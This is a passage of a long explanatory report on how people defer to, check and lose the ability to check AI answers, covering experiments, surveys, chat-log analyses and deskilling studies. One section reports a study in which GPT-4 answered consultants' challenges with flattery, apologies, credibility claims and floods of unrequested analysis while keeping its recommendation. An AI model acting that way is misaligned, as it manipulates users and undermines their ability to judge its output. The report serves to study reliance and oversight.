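| Higher need for cognition | × 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| Pay and feedback | × 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.93 |
| Higher fluid intelligence | × 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Suppose 80 people follow the AI's wrong answer for every 20 who reject it and solve the puzzle, which is odds of 4 to 1. Pay and feedback would lower the odds to about 1.5 to 1, or 60 people against 40. A difference of one standard deviation in fluid intelligence would have almost exactly the same effect. On this measure, differences between people matter about as much as pay and feedback, though the estimate for pay and feedback is very imprecise.

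Jones and colleagues found a much smaller role for temperament. In their first three experiments, a difference of one standard deviation in need for cognition changed the chance of accepting the adviser's answer by 3.9 percentage points, while feedback about a bad adviser changed it by 27 points. Their estimate for need for cognition covers both good and bad advice, which may be one reason it is smaller.

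In these experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start, but were not detectably less likely to give in to the adviser. Only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced", so the results are weak evidence about real experts.

Confidence helped people who were right to resist the AI's wrong answer. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI would persuade 82 per cent of people who were right and 50 per cent sure, but 60 per cent of those who were 90 per cent sure. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, because 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately misleading, so confidence is probably a better guide in ordinary life.

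### When following the AI makes sense

Wharton Executive Education (2026) summed up Shaw and Nave's results by writing that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." Their own figures support a more favourable view of deference. Suppose the AI is right on a share x of the puzzles, and people behave as they did in Study 1. Their average accuracy is then

71.0x + 31.5(1 − x)

People solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles alone, 71.0 per cent when the assistant was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. At those rates, an assistant would have helped on average if it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles, which is (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5). The one in the experiment was right about half of the time, which gives an average score of about 51 per cent, 5 points better than working alone.

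The break-even point depends on how well people do without AI. The same calculation for Study 3 gives a break-even point of about 31 per cent for people without pay or feedback and 53 per cent for those with both. These figures are rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without the assistant. They suggest that a mediocre AI can help people who make little effort and slightly harm those who try hard.

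When an AI tool is good, avoiding it becomes a worse mistake than relying on it too much. In the untimed half of Study 2, people who used the assistant at most once solved 51.5 per cent of the puzzles. Those who used it more often solved 80.0 per cent when it was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong, or about 50 per cent on average. If the assistant had been right nine times out of ten and they had behaved the same way, they would have averaged 74 per cent.

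As in Huang and colleagues' model, people gain less from spotting a tool's errors when the tool is more accurate. Raising the override rate from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent catches about 11 more errors per 100 consultations if the AI is wrong half the time, but about one more if it is wrong once in 20 times.

People may behave differently at other error rates. They might follow a more reliable assistant more often, which would make its rare errors harder to catch. The calculation also counts every error equally, so it doesn't apply where one wrong answer does more harm than several right ones can offset. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may even be the best choice when the system is statistically better than its user.

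Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence by choosing questions that the AI would get wrong, but their participants didn't know that. In the paid version of the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were 73.5 per cent confident on average. At that confidence, they could expect to gain about 5 cents by answering and nothing by declining, so answering was sensible given what they believed. Their mistake was to trust the AI too much on this kind of question. Their belief would have been closer to the truth with a better model, since GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether AI reduces "I don't know" answers as much when it is usually right.

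Trust in a good tool is a weaker defence for the puzzles. It explains why people accept the tool's answers in general, but people who evaluated each answer should still have rejected many more of the wrong ones. Pay and feedback raised the difference between how often participants followed right and wrong answers from 8 to 35 points, so many could evidently judge the answers better than they usually did.

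None of these experiments measured how well people check when they can look something up. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to consulting other sources. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had searched for a better one. People in these experiments could have overridden the AI because they reasoned carefully, had prior knowledge or simply distrusted it, and only careful reasoning counts as checking.

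## How often people check AI answers, and how often checking catches the error

At work, unlike in most of these experiments, people can check an AI's answer by looking it up, recalculating it or asking a colleague. How well this protects them from the AI's errors depends on two rates. The checking rate is the share of AI answers a person checks. The detection rate is the share of errors in those checked answers that the person finds. Multiplying the two gives the share of all errors the person catches.

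Suppose two accountants, Priya and Daniel, each receive 200 AI answers, 20 of them wrong. Priya rereads nearly all of hers and catches one in ten of the errors in them. Daniel checks far fewer, but he recalculates the figures and catches eight in ten of the errors in the answers he checks.

| | Checking rate | Detection rate | Share of errors caught | Errors missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
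| Priya | 90% | 10% | 9% | 18.2 |
| Daniel | 30% | 80% | 24% | 15.2 |

Priya would rank far ahead of Daniel in a survey of how often people check AI answers. But she would catch only 10 per cent of the errors even if she checked every answer, compared with 72 per cent if she used Daniel's method on the answers she already checks.

The multiplication assumes that errors are as common among the answers a person checks as among the rest. If Daniel is good at spotting suspicious answers, the 30 per cent he checks might contain 60 per cent of the errors, and he would catch 48 per cent of all the errors. If wrong answers look more convincing than right ones, he would catch less than 24 per cent.

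### What workers say about checking

Two accounts of the same survey seem to disagree about how often employees check AI output. Melbourne Business School's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66 per cent of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which gives the full results, shows that 56 per cent verify the accuracy of AI output before using it "most of the time" or "always", and that only 4 per cent never do.

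The questionnaire explains the difference. Asked how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 34 per cent of employees answered never, 24 per cent rarely, and 42 per cent sometimes, often or very often. The 66 per cent in the press release is everyone who did not answer "never", including people who had done it once. Someone who usually checks but sometimes doesn't is counted in both headline figures. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22 per cent of them are in both (66 + 56 − 100).

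The survey sampled more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 58 per cent of whom intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The share who had relied on AI output without evaluating it was lower in two rich countries, Australia (57 per cent) and New Zealand (51 per cent), according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) country summaries.

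These figures count people rather than answers, so they don't show what share of answers gets checked. If everyone used AI equally often, and "most of the time or always" meant checking 80 per cent of answers while "rarely to sometimes" meant 30 per cent, workers would check about 57 per cent of all answers. If the two phrases meant 60 and 10 per cent, which is also consistent with the survey, the total would fall to about 38 per cent.

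People may also want to appear careful, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers warn that their survey may understate careless use even though it was anonymous. Of the employees surveyed, 56 per cent said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, so either they had not checked its output or their checks had failed. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless and inappropriate use (a correlation of 0.31), which fits the older finding that busy people monitor machines less closely.

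Trust in the tool also seems to matter. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. In the paper's own survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, those who trusted AI and used it routinely also reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework. Prior experience with AI did not prevent this, and students who were confident with computers were more prone to it. Both surveys rely on what people say about their own thinking, and neither can show that trust caused the difference.

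### What conversation logs show

Chat logs record what people did, but only inside the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. It recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, including questioning Claude's reasoning, pointing out missing context and checking facts.

Users built on or refined Claude's earlier answers in 85.7 per cent of the conversations. They were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning in those conversations as in the others, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the difference as 14.7 percentage points. These figures imply that users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 18 per cent of the conversations with refinement and 3 per cent of those without, or about 16 per cent overall. The same calculation implies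 that users identified missing context in about 20 per cent of all the conversations.

The log misses checks that users make outside the conversation, such as opening a source in another window, running the code or noticing a mistake from memory. The gap between this 16 per cent and the 56 per cent of workers who say they usually verify therefore does not show that people exaggerate. The log also counts some behaviour that protects people poorly, since a user can ask Claude to explain its reasoning and then believe a bad explanation. Longer conversations also give users more chances to show each of the 11 behaviours, which could explain part of the link between refinement and questioning.

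In about an eighth of the logged conversations, Claude produced a document, a piece of code, an app or something similar. Users gave more instructions in these conversations than in the others, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning (about 13 per cent, compared with 16 per cent) and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context (about 16 per cent, compared with 21 per cent).

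Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to question work that looks finished. But users may also care less about facts when they ask for a screen design, or they may test an app by using it. Testing by use would mean that people check finished products more effectively than chat answers.

### One clinician's detection rate

To measure the detection rate, researchers have to know which AI answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues used Collab-CXR, a dataset in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 cases. Each clinician read the same cases with and without an AI's predictions, at least two weeks apart, and ten radiologists provided expert diagnoses. Huang and colleagues set a strict standard, counting a reading as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. If mistakes were independent, someone who judged each condition correctly 94.4 per cent of the time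 would get all 14 right in only about 45 per cent of cases.

They worked through the figures for one clinician and 38 cases. The clinician got 44.7 per cent right alone, the AI got 36.8 per cent right, and the clinician got 39.5 per cent right with the AI's help. In whole cases, that is 17, 14 and 15. The model treats the one extra case, 15 instead of 14, as an AI error that the clinician caught and corrected. The AI was wrong on 24 cases, and the clinician's chance of correcting a case after noticing an error is taken to be the unaided success rate, 17 in 38. The detection rate is therefore

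(1/38) ÷ (24/38 × 17/38) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 per cent. The clinician did not seem to be rushing. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking took about 62 per cent as long as reading a case unaided, and that the clinician's effort was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the detection curve they fitted, full effort would have raised the detection rate only to about 10 per cent. This clinician resembles Priya, who would gain little from checking more and a lot from checking differently.

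However, the estimate depends on a single X-ray. The detection rate would have been 19 per cent with one more case right and zero with one fewer. It would also be higher, about 21 per cent, if the cases the AI got wrong were harder and the clinician could get only 20 per cent of them right.

The checking time is uncertain too. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and Huang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the time spent handling the software. They also left out the 4.9 per cent of cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI, which makes the assisted results look better than they were. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to apply their model, not as a test of it.

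Repeating the calculation for all 33 clinicians, with more cases each, would be a much better test of the claim about checkers. It would show whether some clinicians reliably catch more of the AI's errors, and whether those clinicians were already better without the AI.

### Feeling able to check

Many people believe they can check an answer when they can't. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany three times over about six months. They argue that the hard part of solving problems with AI has moved from finding a solution to verifying it.

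Participants received the same four mathematical problems in each survey. The first asked for 20 per cent of 150, the second was about a right-angled triangle, the third about the probability of two successive draws, and the fourth about maximising profit within given limits. Participants could use ChatGPT, and said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The table shows the third survey.

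| Problem | Asked ChatGPT | Thought the solution was correct | Thought they could prove it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 4.5% | 100% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Triangle | 43.5% | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Probability | 59.1% | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Maximum profit | 63.6% | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% |

Confidence hardly fell as the problems became harder, but accuracy halved. Another table in the paper gives accuracy on the last problem as 13.0 per cent, but the count of 11 right answers out of 23 gives 47.8 per cent.

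The columns do not cover the same people, because some participants skipped the questions about confidence. The 93.8 per cent for the last problem is 15 people out of 16. Since only 11 participants solved the problem, at least four of those 15 were wrong. That is solid evidence that a few people were overconfident, but it doesn't show how common overconfidence is.

The evidence that checking became harder over time is weaker. The share of participants who felt able to check solutions to difficult problems rose from 85.7 per cent in the first survey to 91.4 in the second, then fell to 68.1 in the third. Over the same period, the share using AI for such problems rose from 52.4 to 73.9 per cent. But on the maximum-profit problem, the share who thought they could prove their solution rose from 66.7 to 80.0 per cent. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers, and the group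 changed each time, so a few people joining or leaving could produce shifts of this size.

The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent, while accuracy across the four problems stayed about the same, at 75.0, 76.1 and 72.3 per cent. The study had no comparison group without AI, and it does not report accuracy separately for people who asked ChatGPT and people who didn't. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test participants' ability to verify answers. They suggest giving people AI solutions with deliberate errors and counting how many they find, which would measure the detection rate directly.

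In the third survey, 69.6 per cent of participants said they used AI to check whether something was correct, up from 52.4 per cent in the first. Some of them may have done more checking by asking more questions of the same kind of tool that produced the answer.

### Challenging the AI in the chat

A field study of management consultants shows that checking an AI's answer by arguing with it can go wrong. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Walsh, describes the study, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's suggestions by asking for clarification or justification, or by pointing out inconsistencies.

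GPT-4's replies usually defended its original conclusion, and more strongly the more the consultants pushed. The first replies added statistics and analysis that supported the conclusion. When consultants persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, the replies combined claims about GPT-4's credibility with more arguments and more attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 gave users large amounts of analysis they had not requested, which could overwhelm them and lead them to set aside their own expert judgement.

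*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the wider study included 244 consultants. If the 72 were the only ones who tried to validate an answer in their chat with GPT-4, about 30 per cent of the group did so. Others may have checked the figures themselves without mentioning it there.

Downes's stronger objection is that the researchers studied OpenAI's 2023 model. Newer models may respond to challenges differently, and one that gives in too easily would cause the opposite problem by abandoning right answers whenever a user doubted them. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defends its recommendation is doing what a consultant might do. This objection is probably mistaken, since the task resembles the one GPT-4 handled badly in the earlier consulting experiment, where graders marked the recommendations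 against a correct answer.

Challenging an AI's answer can reveal little about whether it is right. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user challenges every answer. The AI keeps 76 of its 80 right answers and 17 of its 20 wrong ones. Of the 93 answers it keeps, 82 per cent are right, barely more than the original 80 per cent. Now suppose the user instead recalculates every answer, and gets the same result as the AI on 76 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Of the 77 answers that match, 99 per cent are right.

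### Which checks find errors

A check is useful to the extent that it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, so recalculating, consulting an independent source and running a test generally work better than rereading. Rereading can reveal a contradiction or a figure that seems too large, but an invented court case reads just like a real one. Searching a legal database can show whether the case exists.

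Asking the same model again is a slightly better check than rereading its answer, because some errors are random. Using hypotheses from articles in leading journals, *Unstable Intelligence* (2025) found that a generative AI tool can contradict itself about whether the same statement is true. A contradiction is a good reason to look further, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat a mistake.

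Suppose an AI makes 20 errors. Ten are misconceptions that it repeats every time, and ten are slips that have an even chance of changing when the user asks again. Asking once more reveals about five errors. Asking ten more times reveals nearly all the slips but none of the misconceptions, so repeated asking never catches more than half the errors. Some right answers will change too, and the user still has to work out which version to believe. Asking a different model helps only with errors that the two models do not share.

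A second human check also helps more when it is independent of the first. If two people each find 40 per cent of errors independently, together they find 64 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If both catch only the same obvious errors, the second person adds nothing. A colleague who has already seen the AI's answer is less independent than one who works from the original documents, and a website that copied its facts from a chatbot may not be independent.

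Splitting the same effort into more rounds of checking doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Huang and colleagues extended their model to several equal rounds of checking. With the curve they fitted to the clinician's results, ten short checks in the model found exactly as many errors as one long check with the same total effort. Several rounds help if the checker looks for something new in each, such as checking the arithmetic in one and the sources in another.

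Even a good check can cover only part of an answer. In a maximum-profit problem like the one in the German study, a person can put the AI's plan into the equations and confirm within a minute that it respects the limits and earns the stated profit. This doesn't show that the plan earns the highest possible profit. In a small problem where the limits and the profit are all linear, a best plan lies at one of the corners of the permitted region, so calculating the profit at every corner shows whether the AI's plan is the best available. Someone who doesn't know this may check only the limits and the stated profit, and sincerely report having verified the answer.

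Opening an article cited in an AI answer confirms that the article exists, but a person has to read the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim. Even a passage that supports the claim may be out of date. Two people who both say they checked the source may therefore catch very different shares of the errors.

### When AI agents produce more than a person can read

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can produce far more work than one person can review. How often people check then depends more on their time than on their diligence. In another extension of their model, Huang and colleagues found that limited time or attention can make thorough checking impossible and lead workers to delegate with less scrutiny.

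Suppose a reviewer can check 40 documents a day and finds 60 per cent of the errors in them. An AI tool produces 40 documents a day, and a tenth of them contain an error. A better tool makes half as many errors per document but produces ten times as many documents.

| | Older tool | Newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 40 | 400 |
| Documents with an error | 4 | 20 |
| Documents checked | 40 | 40, chosen at random |
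| Errors caught | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Errors missed | 1.6 | 18.8 |
| Share of finished documents with an error | 4.0% | 4.7% |

The newer agents are twice as accurate, yet the finished documents are slightly worse on average because nine tenths of them go unchecked. A firm may accept 18.8 errors for 360 extra documents if each error is cheap to fix later, but not if one could harm a patient.

Choosing what to check becomes more valuable in this situation. If the reviewer could pick out 40 documents that contained half of the errors, they would catch 6 errors instead of 1.2. Knowing where an agent tends to fail and which mistakes would be serious would help the reviewer choose.

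Random checks catch few errors, but they are still useful. In this example, the reviewer has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one error among the 40 documents (1 − 0.97^40). Finding one can be enough reason to send the whole batch back or change the agent's instructions. The reviewer is then judging the process that produced the documents, much as a factory inspector does with a sample of parts.

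Automatic tests can cover every item. A test that detects 60 per cent of errors would find 12 of the 20 without anyone reading the documents, though someone would still have to deal with the failures and any false alarms. Such tests work best for code and calculations, where a program can recognise a wrong result, and less well for a strategy memo.

For other kinds of work, Walsh reports that the consulting researchers recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. They also advise people to check facts outside the chat. Fatigue does not affect a judge agent, but it can make the same mistakes as the first system. Tests can have the same problem. If an agent gets a tax rule wrong and writes both the program and its test, the incorrect program will pass.

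A person who supervises agents may protect their work better by writing one good test, based on their own reading of the tax rule, than by spending the day reading code. Writing such a test takes knowledge of the subject as well as willingness to check, so the advantage may go to people who already have that knowledge.

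## How using AI changes the ability to check it later

Someone who writes a good test for an AI agent's work draws on knowledge that came from doing such work themselves. If AI now does that work, fewer people may gain the knowledge, and those who have it may lose it. The argument that this would make the gap between checkers and passive users grow describes a feedback loop:

1. People who accept AI answers unchecked do less of the work themselves.
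2. With less practice, they become worse at it.
3. Because they are worse at it, they notice fewer of the AI's errors.
4. Because they notice fewer errors, they check less, and the loop starts again.

There is good evidence for the first two steps, at least over short periods. The evidence for the third is indirect, and nobody has followed the same people through all four.

### Practice that no longer happens

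In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school to test how practising mathematics with AI affects students' performance when they no longer have it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as using input from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

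*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice scores were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. But when students later worked without AI, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. If the group without AI in practice averaged 60 marks out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

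GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that its users did not do significantly better than the control group in the exam. Their practice scores had more than doubled, so those scores were a very poor guide to what they had learned.

Students outside experiments also seem to practise less. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics learning platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading and moving parts of a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, study time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9 per cent among college students, 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 9.0 per cent among middle-school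 students. It did not change detectably in Grade 5.

The time college students spent on the two kinds of problem diverged when they took a placement test without supervision, but not when they took the same test under supervision. This suggests that students had not simply become faster at word problems.

The supervised test also suggests that students now know less. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by about 25 per cent under supervision and rose by 85 per cent without it. If 60 per cent of students used to get a question right, these changes would mean that 53 per cent now do so under supervision and 74 per cent without it. A college that saw only the unsupervised results would think its students had improved.

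The 25 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues also had no direct record of who used AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. The pattern fits the first two steps of the loop well, but it can't show that the students who skipped practice were the ones who later did badly.

### Giving up sooner

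AI help may also make people give up on problems sooner, which matters because checking an answer often takes persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,222 people in three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions, which participants could skip.

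| Experiment | Right, never had AI | Right, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2. Fractions | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with failed attention checks, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The remaining control group was probably better at fractions than the AI group from the start.

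The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The difference in right answers shrank to 6 points but was still too large to put down to chance, while the difference in skipping could be due to chance. So the evidence that people did worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them might explain the result.

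Participants received the same payment regardless of how well they did, and people who had just lost a helpful tool may have seen little point in trying. Liu and colleagues suggest a deeper cause. Once people get used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder, which makes them more likely to use AI the next time. They also lose chances to find out what they can do unaided. This would help drive the loop, but the experiments did not test it.

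### Learning to find errors

The closest test of the third step is an experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) with 52 people who used the programming language Python at least once a week. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

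Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15 percentage points. A summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them. This is a concern because programmers need this skill to check AI code. However, the quiz did not ask anyone to review an AI's work, and the researchers had not originally planned to compare types of question.

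They also watched screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
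| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. This doesn't prove that asking questions preserves learning, because the groups were small and people chose their own approach. More curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more.

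The people who scored lowest often asked the AI to verify their code instead of working out for themselves whether it was right. They were also the slowest. A survey of how often people check AI-assisted work might have counted them among the most careful.

This experiment used a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people using a chatbot at least have to think about what to ask.

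### Temporary and lasting losses

Most of these tests took place soon after people used AI. A drop in performance at that point could come from tiredness or a brief loss of concentration, and might disappear by the next day.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) measured unaided skill at two points. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions on telling real news from fake. In each session, they judged four headlines with pictures on their own, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without AI.

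Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from fake items.

The test at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting change, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. On that test, accuracy fell by 6.8 points between the first and last sessions, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the larger, 15-point drop, and that people partly recovered between sessions. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a drop from performance before the study, but the paper compares the tests that followed the chatbot discussions.

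The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could also have lowered the scores. Each person judged only four new items at a time, so a fall of 15.3 points equals about 0.6 of an item per person.

Rani and colleagues also compared what participants wrote in the first and last sessions. They classed 27 per cent as "progressive learners", who began by doubting the AI and came to feel that it was teaching them. MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. But the decline is an average for all 67 participants, so some of those who felt they were improving may have been right.

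Another 21 per cent were "dependency developers", who moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. This category is shaky because the paper uses the same participant, and the same quotation about being "fairly passive", to illustrate both this group and a group of "growing skeptics" who distanced themselves from the AI. Someone who notices their own passivity could be dependent on the AI or starting to rely on it less.

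Evidence from medicine also leaves open whether the loss lasts. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who began using such a system routinely. Before the change, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent. Sánchez notes that this was a single before-and-after study, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

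In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
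| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but there is little evidence of a lasting gain. Although their later rate of 36.3 per cent was higher than their rate before AI, the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues took into account which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies after AI, which pushed up the average.

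Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided colonoscopies while the doctors were still using AI for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that intends to keep using AI, because its doctors would have no period without it in which to recover.

The Norwegian results are also compatible with a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in their rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the earlier study. The results for the less experienced doctors are uncertain too, because three of them performed so few colonoscopies after AI.

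### Skills that people keep

Some people keep what they learn from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support agents became more productive with an AI assistant. When the assistant unexpectedly stopped working, agents who had used it still resolved issues faster than they had before they got it. Tsipursky cautions that this evidence comes from one kind of work in one company and is weaker than a long-term randomised test of what people retain.

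Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain why the agents gained and the Turkish students lost. An agent can adapt a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and use that experience in the next chat. A student who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. No study has tested this explanation by varying the feedback while keeping the task the same.

The harm from copying may also depend on the type of output, and may be least when the output is an example to follow in future work. A good way to calm an angry customer works again with the next one, so an agent practices something useful even by copying it, whereas the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next.

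AI can also teach mathematics when its help is controlled. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But they studied only six doctors and used existing records, so differences between the doctors could easily explain the result.

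These results make it hard to defend a general claim that AI erodes ability. In the Argentine trial, too, people who had used AI explained the business problem afterwards at least as well as those who had worked alone. But people can keep a skill without keeping the ability to catch the AI's mistakes. A support agent may learn better phrases from the assistant without becoming better at noticing when it gets a refund policy wrong.

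### Losing the skill and losing the habit

People can catch fewer AI errors over time because they lose the skill to spot them or because they lose the habit of checking. Suppose an accountant checks half of an AI's answers and finds 60 per cent of the errors in them, which is 30 per cent of all the errors. If the accountant's skill declines and they find only 40 per cent of the errors in the answers they check, the share of all errors caught falls to 20 per cent. If their skill is intact but they check only a quarter of the answers, the share falls to 15 per cent. More practice at accounting would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

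The trials of skill loss measured what people could do without AI, not whether they had become less likely to check it. Other experiments suggest that the habit of checking can weaken much faster than any skill could fade. Jones and colleagues found a difference after only four conversations, too few for students to have forgotten much physics. Students who had just seen an AI adviser proved right four times were much more likely to follow its first wrong answer than students who had not seen it proved right.

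Tsipursky makes a similar distinction about the consulting experiment in which GPT-4 led consultants to the wrong answer on a hard task. They showed poor judgement about when to rely on the tool, but no sign of having lost professional knowledge.

Losing a skill also affects some checks more than others. A student who has forgotten how to add fractions can't verify an AI's sum by hand, but a lawyer who has forgotten the details of a case can still look it up. The loop is therefore most plausible where checking means redoing the work or spotting something by eye, as in debugging or colonoscopy.

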